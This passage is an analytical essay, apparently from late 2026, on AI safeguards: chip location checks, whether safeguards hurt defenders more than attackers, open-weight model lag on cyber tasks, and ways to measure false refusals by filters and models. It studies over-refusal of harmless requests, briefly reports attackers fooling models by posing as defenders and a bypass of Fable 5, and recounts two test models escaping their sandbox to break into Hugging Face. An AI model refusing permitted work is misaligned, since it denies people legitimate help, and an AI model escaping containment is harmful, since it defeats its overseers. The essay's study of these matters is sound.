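CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill calls for a location check, not a lock. The check would run separately from the chip's main work and couldn't read the owner's data, slow the chip or stop it. A software update could add the check, so chip makers wouldn't need to build anything like the Clipper Chip into the hardware. Companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

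This is a good answer, for location checks, to the claim that any lock is a weakness. The checking software, like any software, might still have a fault that exposes an owner to attack, but a false result couldn't switch off a hospital's scanner.

However, the group overstates its case when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. A chip maker could still add one, and a later law could require it. Opponents have some reason to fear that a modest requirement will lead to a stronger one, because CNAS openly saw an advantage in installing controls before anyone needed them, so that governments could respond quickly to new threats.

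Supporters of offline licences need a different answer, and CNAS offers part of one. It argues that licences don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and that leading chips already contain much of the necessary technology. Nvidia's H100, for example, checks that its firmware is genuine before it starts. CNAS also wants these controls mainly on data-centre chips, so many of the devices on Nvidia's list would be unaffected.

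Under Petrie's design, someone who stole the regulator's signing key could create licences for chips that shouldn't run, but couldn't stop other people's chips with the key alone. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two thirds of them, to make such a theft harder.

Nvidia's objection still applies to the licence issuer. Anyone who kept the issuer offline for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it, without touching the chips. Spare licences would buy time to repair the damage, but they also delay the regulator, as in the example of the 10,000 chips.

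### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The bill would give owners some choice about how to comply. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and ping-based checks. The owner of a data centre that keeps its chips off the internet for security wouldn't have to connect them, but would still have to receive inspectors or produce certificates.

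Nvidia's industry association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm the remark. But Nvidia's decision that month to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. CSET's doubts about how much location checks would achieve are a more serious objection.

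The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July, an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks, *Tech* (2026), reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include it and two other bills on chip exports.

It still wasn't law on December 3. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that a security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had revived interest in the bills, and that the defence bill might carry them past a presidential veto. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. His estimate covers the whole group of measures, so the chance for location checks alone could be lower.

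If the bill passes with those options intact, a neocloud that already runs Fleet Intelligence may have little more to do. The bill would probably most affect a small foreign buyer with an isolated data centre, which would have to pay for audits or find an American company to vouch for it, but neither owner would need a licence to keep its chips running.

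## Whether attackers lose as much as legitimate users

A safeguard can cost legitimate users a good deal and still leave them safer, as long as attackers lose more. Many security professionals think that AI safeguards do the reverse. Their complaint goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers can get models that are about as good as the restricted ones and have no safeguards.
2. Attackers will use those models.
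3. Defenders can't do the same, because contracts and the law bind them.
4. Safeguards therefore slow defenders down while barely affecting attackers, which helps attackers on balance.

*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology vendor WWT, argues that blanket refusals by hosted models stop "little determined offense while reliably obstructing defense". Uren (2026) wrote in a security newsletter in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about access to Mythos moot.

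### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

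A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out in early November. The average lag has been fairly stable, though. *Open-weight models*, a page listing Epoch AI's research on the subject, puts it at around three months in October 2025 and around four in May 2026.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on an index that Epoch AI builds from security tests, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some scores come from only a few tests, so small differences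 don't mean much.

Britain's AI Security Institute had published a similar estimate in the summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short security tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test probably overstates what any of these models could do against a well-run one.

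The two estimates don't show that the gap has widened again since the summer. AISI measured the time between the two models' releases, whereas Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so GLM-5.3's lag would be roughly four to six months by AISI's method.

Open-weight models may also be further behind than their scores on public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

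The claim that these models lack effective safeguards is easier to accept. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. However, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

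An attacker can therefore download a model close to the best hacking models of April 2026, but not one close to the best models of autumn. Uren's "moot" is too strong unless the difference between the April and autumn models is unimportant.

### What a few months are worth

The lag between closed and open-weight models protects people only because the closed models have safeguards. If Anthropic and OpenAI sold access to their best models without any, an attacker could use them on release day instead of waiting for an open-weight equivalent. People who make this complaint tend to compare an attacker who has an unrestricted model with a defender who has a restricted one, and overlook that removing the restrictions would give both of them a better model.

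AISI describes the lag as preparation time. In an invented example, defenders with early access find a flaw in January, the software's developer needs two months to fix it, and open-weight models can't find it until July. If all users install the fix within two months of its release, they are protected by May, before attackers can use those models to find the flaw. If some take seven months, they are exposed from July to October.

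A published fix can end that head start early, because it reveals something about the flaw and often comes out some time before it reaches users. In an offline test reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, by Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. The model needed no human help, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, although the researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

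Open-weight models are months behind at finding flaws, but that makes little difference for a flaw defenders have already found. The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security*, which urges the industry to use the remaining time, says the hard part left is deploying the fixes.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October that strained the people who respond to them, and suggests that this looks like the system working. That may well be true, but the number of disclosed flaws doesn't show how many of them attackers had found first, or how many users have installed the fixes.

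All of this concerns software. A similar lag in biology would help defenders much less, because a few months may be enough to update a browser but are unlikely to be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### Which models attackers have used

Developers of closed models still catch attackers using them, so not all attackers have moved to unrestricted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include hacking, surveillance, conventional weapons and biology. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) says that one operation, linked to Iran, used Claude to help target US naval forces.

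OpenAI has found much the same with ChatGPT. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation that was probably Russian and a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose users wanted help with phishing. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a network of fake personas that used ChatGPT to write posts and automate its work on several social media platforms. Not all of these people are attackers in the sense of wanting to cause serious harm, since an influence campaign can go unread and be only a nuisance.

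It isn't obvious why they stay with closed models. Price can't be the reason, at least for hacking. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. Perhaps closed models do the work better or are easier to set up.

Many attackers also use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that they may use different models at different points in an operation. The Russian operation seems to have used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. If one company blocks a step, attackers can try it with another company's model, so a single developer's safeguard may hinder them very little. OpenAI also acknowledges that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to do real harm.

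These reports show that some attackers do use models with safeguards, but they are much less useful for estimating how many attackers the safeguards deter. The developer has no record of someone who hears about the filters and never opens an account. It also can't distinguish an attacker who gives up after a refusal from one who downloads GLM instead. Telling those two apart would take evidence from outside the company, such as the models that police find on seized computers.

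The September report illustrates this difficulty. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse it describes involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Fable's safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 was on general release for only about nine weeks of the nine months, and some attackers may have used it undetected. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical, so they can't be treated as a representative sample.

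Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025) predicted that within a year attackers would be running models on their own machines, where developers couldn't see them. Some evidently still weren't doing so by August 2026, but the developers' reports would look much the same even if most attackers had moved to their own machines.

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, states as fact that state-sponsored groups banned by developers switched to models they host themselves, but gives no source. The claim is plausible, since such groups have the money and skill to switch. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that attackers can be AI experts too, and argues that safeguards might slow harmful uses only temporarily. A safeguard on a closed model probably hinders a state's hackers least and unskilled criminals most.

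### What defenders can turn to

Bianco's article is the fullest statement of the defenders' side. It appeared in August on the blog of Cisco Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, which sells security products. The "safety penalty" in its title is the time security staff lose when a safeguard meant for the general public blocks legitimate work, such as unscrambling malware. Bianco thinks this loss was acceptable when closed models were far ahead, but no longer is, because open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning and the safeguards on closed models have become stricter.

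Bianco's main example is the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company describes the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff sent the log to leading closed models to reconstruct what had happened, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

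So the loss was real, but its size is unclear. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response, though Hugging Face doesn't say how long any delay lasted. The company also found an advantage in running the model on its own systems, since neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left them. It added that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

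The episode is also a poor example of attackers choosing unrestricted models, because no criminal chose the model. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it. SANS, which trains security staff, later explained that the attack came from two OpenAI models that were being tested on hacking with reduced safeguards. They had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face while looking for the answers. As WWT concedes, the case shows what a frontier model can do without its refusals, which is why models are built to refuse.

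Nobody disputes that the safeguards blocked the investigators, but the people drawing lessons from this have an interest in promoting them. Hugging Face's business depends on people using open models. Rob T. Lee, whose SANS article also recommends testing an open-weight model in advance, co-wrote the post-mortem he was publicising, and he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason.

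Other defenders have switched for everyday work. A much-repeated account of security firms turning to Chinese open-weight models comes from TechCrunch, which published it on July 23. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, a Russian article that draws on it, reports a wider range of views than the complaint suggests:

- Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the American companies' policy pushes law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as GLM.
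- Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, says the company uses closed models mainly to work out how software functions. It prefers local models for finding flaws and writing exploits, so that the material never leaves its own systems.
- An employee of a smartphone component maker, whose company isn't in an access programme, says the model stops as soon as it recognises a security task.
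- Some researchers don't consider the filters a serious obstacle, because they use AI only for preparatory work and find the flaws themselves.

RemoteThreat and Crowdfense are in the security business. Crowdfense's reason for running GLM would remain even if every filter disappeared, because an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars and a firm that holds one has good reason not to send it to anyone else's server. So not every defender who runs GLM does so because of safeguards.

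These accounts don't support the claim that contracts and the law keep defenders away from unrestricted models. The law limits which systems a defender may break into, but none of the accounts describes a law or contract that forbade using an open-weight model. The engineer whose one-line fix Claude blocked used one. Money, skill or company policy is more likely to hold other defenders back. Hugging Face had engineers whose job is running open-weight models, and as Bianco says, most organisations don't. A company that refuses to use Chinese models is even worse off, since Ergo is almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

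Developers could help such companies by loosening the filters for anyone doing defensive work. But the security news site teiss reports that attackers in recent breaches convinced models they were doing defensive work, which has made developers wary.

### Uplift as the yardstick

Blocking something that anyone can get elsewhere slows legitimate users down and denies attackers almost nothing. For example, a bypass led to Fable 5's suspension in June, but Anthropic found that weaker models could do what the bypass allowed. One of them was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that no company can withdraw from people who have downloaded it, so the stricter July classifier couldn't keep that ability from a determined attacker.

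Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was trying to get the export controls lifted. It also didn't publish how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance it got. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time, even though both can find it. Success rates, hours or money therefore measure uplift better than whether another model can do the task at all.

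Anthropic, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed a standard for judging how serious a bypass is. Its first criterion is capability gain, meaning how much more the bypass lets someone do than existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. The other three are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A developer can also apply the capability gain criterion to the block itself, by asking what a blocked attacker would use instead and how much worse that tool would be.

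The same test can be applied to defenders. Suppose that a closed model can complete 90 of 100 security tasks, the best open-weight model 70, and the weaker closed model that handles blocked requests 50. (The figures are invented.)

| User | Tasks without the safeguard | Tasks with it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who switches to the open-weight model | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Defender in an access programme | 90 | 90 | 0 |
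| Other defender who switches to the open-weight model | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Other defender who accepts the weaker closed model | 90 | 50 | 40 |

The complaint is right about the defender in the last row, who loses twice as much as the attacker, but not about the defender with approved access, who gains a 20-task advantage over the attacker because of the safeguard. If the open-weight model improved until it could do all 90 tasks, the attacker would lose nothing and that advantage would disappear, but the defender in the last row would still lose 40 tasks.

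Real open-weight models do improve like this, so a block that greatly hinders attackers at first may hinder them little within a year. In April, only closed models could hack as well as GPT-5.5. By October, GLM-5.3 was within two points of it on Epoch AI's index. A filter that still blocked work at that level would mostly affect people who hadn't switched to an open-weight model. They would include many ordinary programmers, but also any attackers still using Claude or ChatGPT, like those in the threat reports.

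## How to measure who bears the cost

Measuring a safeguard's cost begins with finding out who actually loses, and that may not be the party who formally pays. Economists have long dealt with this problem in taxation, where they call it incidence. Suppose a government charges shops a tax of $1 on every lamp they sell. If the shops respond by raising the price 80 cents, they still send the government the whole dollar, but their customers bear 80 cents of it. In a simple competitive market,

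buyers' share = S ÷ (S + D)

Here S is the percentage by which sellers change the quantity they offer when the price changes by 1%, and D is the same figure for the quantity buyers want. The side that responds less to price bears more of the tax, so if S is 2 and D is 0.5, buyers bear 80% of it.

Who bears the cost of a safeguard depends on how easily customers can switch to another model. If Claude refuses a programmer's request, the programmer can move to an open-weight model, and Anthropic loses the sale. A biologist who can't find a comparable model keeps paying for a worse service. As open-weight models improve, more of the cost should shift from customers to the developer.

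| Who bears the cost | Form it can take | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Computation, staff time, lost sales | Running a classifier on every request |
| Customer | Delay, worse answers, lost privacy | A harmless request that goes to a weaker model |
| Excluded user | Work not done, or done by slower means | A tester who can't qualify for an access programme |
| Public | Later medicines and security fixes | A vaccine project that takes longer |

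The public also gets most of the benefit when a safeguard stops an attack.

Computation is the easiest of these costs to measure. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's AAIG team, finds that running a second large model as a filter can raise the cost of a service to as much as 2.7 times the original. The team's own filter, a small add-on that reads the main model's internal activity, added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the cost on the largest model they tested.

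A developer can also use extra computation to avoid blocking its customers' harmless requests. On a collection of harmless instructions, PGuard flagged 0.215% of the answers, which the published rates imply was about 61. A slower reasoning model reviewed only those answers and kept 16 blocked, or 0.056% of the total, so the second check removed roughly three quarters of the mistakes. The developer paid for that check, and a few dozen users waited a little longer for an answer they would otherwise not have got.

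### Sessions, requests or people

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 was that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose the true figure was exactly 5% and everyone had the same number of sessions. The safeguards might have interrupted about one session in 20 for every user. But 2% of users might also have lost 90% of their sessions, with everyone else losing about 3.3%:

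(2% × 90%) + (98% × 3.3%) ≈ 5%

In the second case, the model is nearly useless to one user in 50, although the average is the same. To find out which users are affected, a developer has to count people as well as sessions. It could, for instance, publish the share of users who lost more than a tenth of their sessions.

Sessions also vary widely in length. The blogger cozypet points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a session in a chat window may be little more than one request, while an agent's session can include hundreds of tool calls over several hours. Each call gives the classifier another chance to fire.

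Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, and each has a 0.05% chance of setting off the filter. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is

1 − 0.9995^200 ≈ 9.5%

A developer could truthfully say that this filter affects one call in 2,000 or that it affects nearly one session in ten. Conversely, if 5% of sessions trigger the filter, a user who makes one request per session triggers it in 5% of requests, while the agent triggers it in only about 0.026% of its calls.

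Real calls are unlikely to be independent, because an agent working on one project keeps reading the same files. If a file about malware sets off the filter once, it may do so on every call that includes it. In the extreme case, if the filter flagged either every call in a session or none, the same 0.05% rate per call would affect only 0.05% of sessions, but those sessions would be unusable. Multiplying the rate per call by the number of calls can therefore greatly exaggerate how many sessions a filter interrupts. cozypet is right that the average hides a difference between chat and agents, but measuring that difference requires the developer's logs.

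What happens after an interruption also matters. An agent that falls back to a weaker model may still finish the job, but one that gets an error may lose hours of work. For agents, the share of tasks completed is usually a better measure than either kind of rate.

### Test prompts and everyday requests

A filter's false-refusal rate can depend more on the test than on the filter. *PGuard* compares several filters on XSTest and OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, and on two collections of more ordinary requests, Alpaca (general instructions) and WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot). The table shows the share of prompts that four of the filters blocked.

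| Filter | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |
| WildGuard | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| PGuard (one version) | 10.06% | 2.18% | 0.24% | 7.43% |

The best filter depends on the test used to compare them. WildGuard did best on XSTest, YuFeng-XGuard on OR-Bench, and GradSafe on everyday requests. But GradSafe blocked nearly 15% of the prompts in XSTest, and YuFeng-XGuard, which blocked almost nothing in OR-Bench, blocked about a tenth of WildChat.

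Leaving harmless users alone doesn't make GradSafe the best filter, because a filter that misses most attacks will do that too. On one set of jailbreak prompts, GradSafe scored 0.383 and YuFeng-XGuard scored 0.944, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The Alibaba team counts all of WildChat as harmless, but real users sometimes ask for things that a filter should block, so a few of YuFeng-XGuard's blocks may have been correct.

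Even the choice of prompts within one test can change the result greatly. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran WildGuard on two sets of 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. It blocked 78 prompts in a set chosen to be difficult and 13 in a set they treat as ordinary traffic. It had blocked 8.64% in the Alibaba team's OR-Bench test, so a vendor and a critic could quote genuine OR-Bench results for WildGuard that differ by a factor of nine.

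The sample also has to reflect how people ask. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, gave models the same text with and without a blank image attached. On harmless prompts that sound risky, the image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear change. Three of the four commercial models tested, including Claude, refused plainly neutral prompts hardly more often with the image than without it. The blank image added no information about the request, and no developer had chosen this behaviour as a safeguard. A text-only test would miss these extra refusals, which affect people who attach a file when they ask about something sensitive.

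The researchers also found a mistake in their sampling. They had used the first 100 prompts in a file sorted by category, so all the prompts concerned deception or harassment. When they repeated the test with 30 prompts from each of ten categories, the effect was larger. The worst-affected category differed between models, so no single category could have represented the others.

### Replies that don't help

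A refusal rate gives the same weight to a refusal that someone gets past in a minute by rephrasing and one that delays a project for a week. It can also miss replies that don't refuse but don't help either.

*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse harmless requests when the user sounds upset. Each request began with either a calm sentence or a distressed one, and the rest stayed the same. The distressed opening raised the refusal rate from 17.19% to 21.35% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.25% to 22.91% for Qwen3-8B, two small open-weight models. In one case, Llama gave advice on writing a story about deception when the user sounded calm, but declined and suggested talking to a mental health professional when the user sounded distressed.

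They also sorted each model's replies to 128 harmless, distressed requests by whether they dealt with the task. A sympathetic reply counted as an answer only if it also helped. Llama left 30 requests unanswered and Qwen left 18.

The published percentages imply that 25 of Llama's replies and 27 of Qwen's were counted as refusals, on what appear to be the same 128 requests. A customer who chose the model with fewer refusals would therefore have picked Llama, even though it dealt with 12 fewer requests than Qwen. Llama must have given some replies that were neither refusals nor answers, and Qwen must have given useful help in at least nine replies that counted as refusals.

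Someone in real distress may need sympathy more than the answer. But the openings in this experiment came from templates, and the person had still asked for something specific.

Miao and colleagues then adjusted the models' internal activity to counteract the effect of the distressed opening. Llama answered 112 of the requests instead of 98, and Qwen answered 119 instead of 110. Llama complied with no more harmful requests than before, but Qwen's compliance rose from 0.52% to 2.08%, or from one request to four, judging by the published figures. These numbers are tiny, but if the rise is real, the adjustment moved some of the burden from distressed users to the public.

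One way to account for the severity of wrongful refusals is to measure the time users lose. Suppose one filter wrongly refuses 100 requests, and users take two minutes to rephrase each one. Another wrongly refuses ten, and each refusal delays a specialist by three hours. The first filter makes ten times as many mistakes but wastes a little over three hours, compared with 30 for the second. This measure still omits projects that people abandon, because nobody records hours for work they never did.

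### Refusals that would have happened anyway

Testers should not blame or credit a filter for refusals that the model would have made without it. When a filter blocks a prompt, it sends a fixed message in place of the model's reply. Zhang, Guan and colleagues use this to separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. Testers can count those exact messages as blocks, then look for the model's refusals among the remaining replies.

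The testers first did this with harmful prompts. When WildGuard received disguised prompts as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. Its share rose to 99% when the testers gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no real filter would receive, and was zero when the harmful content never reached it. If the testers had reported only the total number of refusals, the filter would have appeared responsible for all of them in every case.

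For harmless requests, the simplest method is to subtract the refusal rate without the safeguard from the rate with it. The next table shows this difference for SAGE, a safeguard that wraps each request in instructions to check it for harm. The study used 100 harmless prompts on topics similar to those of harmful prompts. Each cell gives the refusal rate without SAGE, the rate with it, and the change in percentage points.

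| Model | Text only | With an unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4% → 59% (+55) | 20% → 88% (+68) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% → 71% (+51) | 79% → 93% (+14) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% → 47% (+35) | 21% → 74% (+53) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 91% (+80) | 78% → 100% (+22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% → 14% (+11) | 63% → 23% (−40) |

Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 93% of harmless prompts with an image attached under SAGE, but it already refused 79% of them without SAGE. SAGE made Claude refuse far fewer of the prompts with images, which the rates with SAGE alone would not show.

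The change in a model's refusal rate can understate the harm a safeguard does. A model that already refuses 79% of harmless prompts can get at most 21 points worse, so a small increase doesn't show that the safeguard is precise. The rate also stays the same if a safeguard causes ten new refusals and prevents ten others, even though ten people lose their answers. To detect this, testers have to compare the results prompt by prompt.

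Some differences are also due to chance. The same study includes a safeguard called ECSO that does nothing unless the user attaches an image, so its results on text amount to a second run of the unprotected models. The refusal rates in the two runs differed by as much as three points, so a rise of two points on 100 prompts is probably due to chance.

Ordinary customers can rarely isolate a safeguard's effect, because other updates also change how well a tool works. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 developers complained that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it perform worse. A customer comparing one month's work with the next could easily blame a new safeguard for a change like that, or miss a safeguard's effect because another update had improved the tool. Comparing Fable with Mythos avoids this problem, but most models have no such counterpart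 on sale.

### How bad a harmful answer has to be

Once testers know how many harmless requests a safeguard blocks and how many harmful answers it prevents, they can work out when the trade is worthwhile. Zhang, Feng and colleagues give a break-even formula:

k* = ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (Δbenign ÷ Δharmful)

- π is the share of all requests that are harmful.
- Δbenign is the rise in the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
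- Δharmful is the fall in the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.
- k* is how many times worse one harmful answer has to be than one false refusal for the safeguard to break even.

They apply it to the blank image as if it were a safeguard. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the image raised false refusals by 51 percentage points and cut harmful answers by 18. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful (π = 1%), the image causes 5,049 extra false refusals (51% of 9,900) and prevents 18 harmful answers (18% of 100), or about 280 false refusals for each harmful answer prevented. The trade is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is more than 280 times as bad as one false refusal. The break-even point of about 53 for the invented classifier at the start comes from the same arithmetic.

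| Model | Δbenign ÷ Δharmful | k* if 10% are harmful | k* if 1% are harmful | k* if 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 26 | 280 | 2,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.8 | 34 | 380 | 3,800 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 61 | 670 | 6,800 |

#### The missing share of harmful requests

Changing the model alters the result by a factor of about 2.4, while changing π from 10% to 0.1% alters it by a factor of about 100. The researchers measured the models but not π, so the result depends most on its least certain input.

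A developer can't get π directly from its filter's log, because most flags may be mistakes and the log doesn't show the attacks that the filter missed. It could have people review a random sample of conversations instead. But if one request in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about a million to find 100 harmful ones, and even then the estimate could easily be off by 20%. Reading a million conversations would also take away a good deal of users' privacy, and lost privacy is one of the burdens the developer is trying to measure.

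π also has to describe the same kind of traffic as the other two figures. The 51-point rise applies to harmless prompts that sound risky, while Claude's refusals of neutral prompts didn't rise at all. Suppose only 5% of harmless requests sound risky. The average rise across all harmless requests is then about 2.6 points, and with π at 1%, the break-even figure falls from 280 to about 14. The figure of 280 is still right if π means the share of harmful requests among those that sound risky, but that share is probably higher than the share among all requests. Someone who combines a false-refusal rate from difficult test prompts with a guess about all traffic will make the safeguard look much worse than it is.

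#### Why the researchers report no single ratio

Zhang, Feng and colleagues report these break-even figures in a supplement but decline to reduce their findings to one exchange rate, mainly because the number of harmful answers prevented is small and tends to shrink as models improve. The break-even figure is a ratio with that number as its denominator, so it becomes less stable as the number approaches zero and is undefined at zero. For GPT-4o mini, the image prevented five harmful answers in 100 prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. The break-even figure at 1% was 670, but it would have been about 840 if the image had prevented four and about 560 if it had prevented six. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was only one prompt. An open-weight model in the study gave harmful answers to only 2% of harmful requests to begin with, which left almost nothing to prevent.

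They also think whoever deploys the model should choose how many false refusals to accept for each harmful answer prevented. That seems right, since the number depends on what the safeguard is meant to prevent. The formula also leaves out how harmful each answer is and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, so it treats every harmful answer prevented as if it would have given real uplift.

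A single ratio also combines everyone's losses, so it doesn't show who bears them. Calculating it separately for each group of users would show this, but would require a false-refusal rate and a value of π for each group.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's published figures for Fable are mostly averages and changes over time. They include the rate of less than 5% of sessions at launch, the 85% fall in biology fallbacks in August and the 60% fall in cyber interventions per session in September. None gives the rate for a working virologist or penetration tester. They also omit the starting level for both falls. A 60% fall could take a user from ten interruptions a day to four, or from one a month to one every ten weeks.

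The company would find it difficult to group users from the general public by profession, because it doesn't know what most of them do. This would be much easier with members of access programmes, who have already said what work they do and whose conversations the company usually keeps. Grouping conversations by subject wouldn't require identifying anyone.

Anthropic doesn't count intended blocks as false positives, so any such breakdown would also need a second rate that includes every legitimate request the filter blocks.

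Appeal outcomes could provide a rough check on how often filters or account reviews make mistakes. If reviewers reversed 60 of every 100 appealed decisions, the original system would clearly need improvement. But that wouldn't mean 60% of all decisions were wrong, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Many users would also never appeal over a single blocked question.

Outside testing of Fable's safeguards has focused on whether they stop attacks. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's filters from before and after the July change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is useful evidence about protection, but a filter that blocked every request would also pass such a test. The public's only evidence that false refusals had increased was the company's acknowledgement.

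The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions noted in June that nobody had independently measured how often Fable 5 wrongly flagged particular kinds of programming request. It advised companies to log the API's refusal codes from their first day using the model. A company's engineers could then mark which blocked requests were harmless and compare the rates of wrongful refusal for its security, web and data teams. This would work only for safeguards that return a refusal code, so it couldn't have detected the hidden limits that Fable 5 launched with. The company also couldn't tell from its log whether the filter had stopped any attackers.
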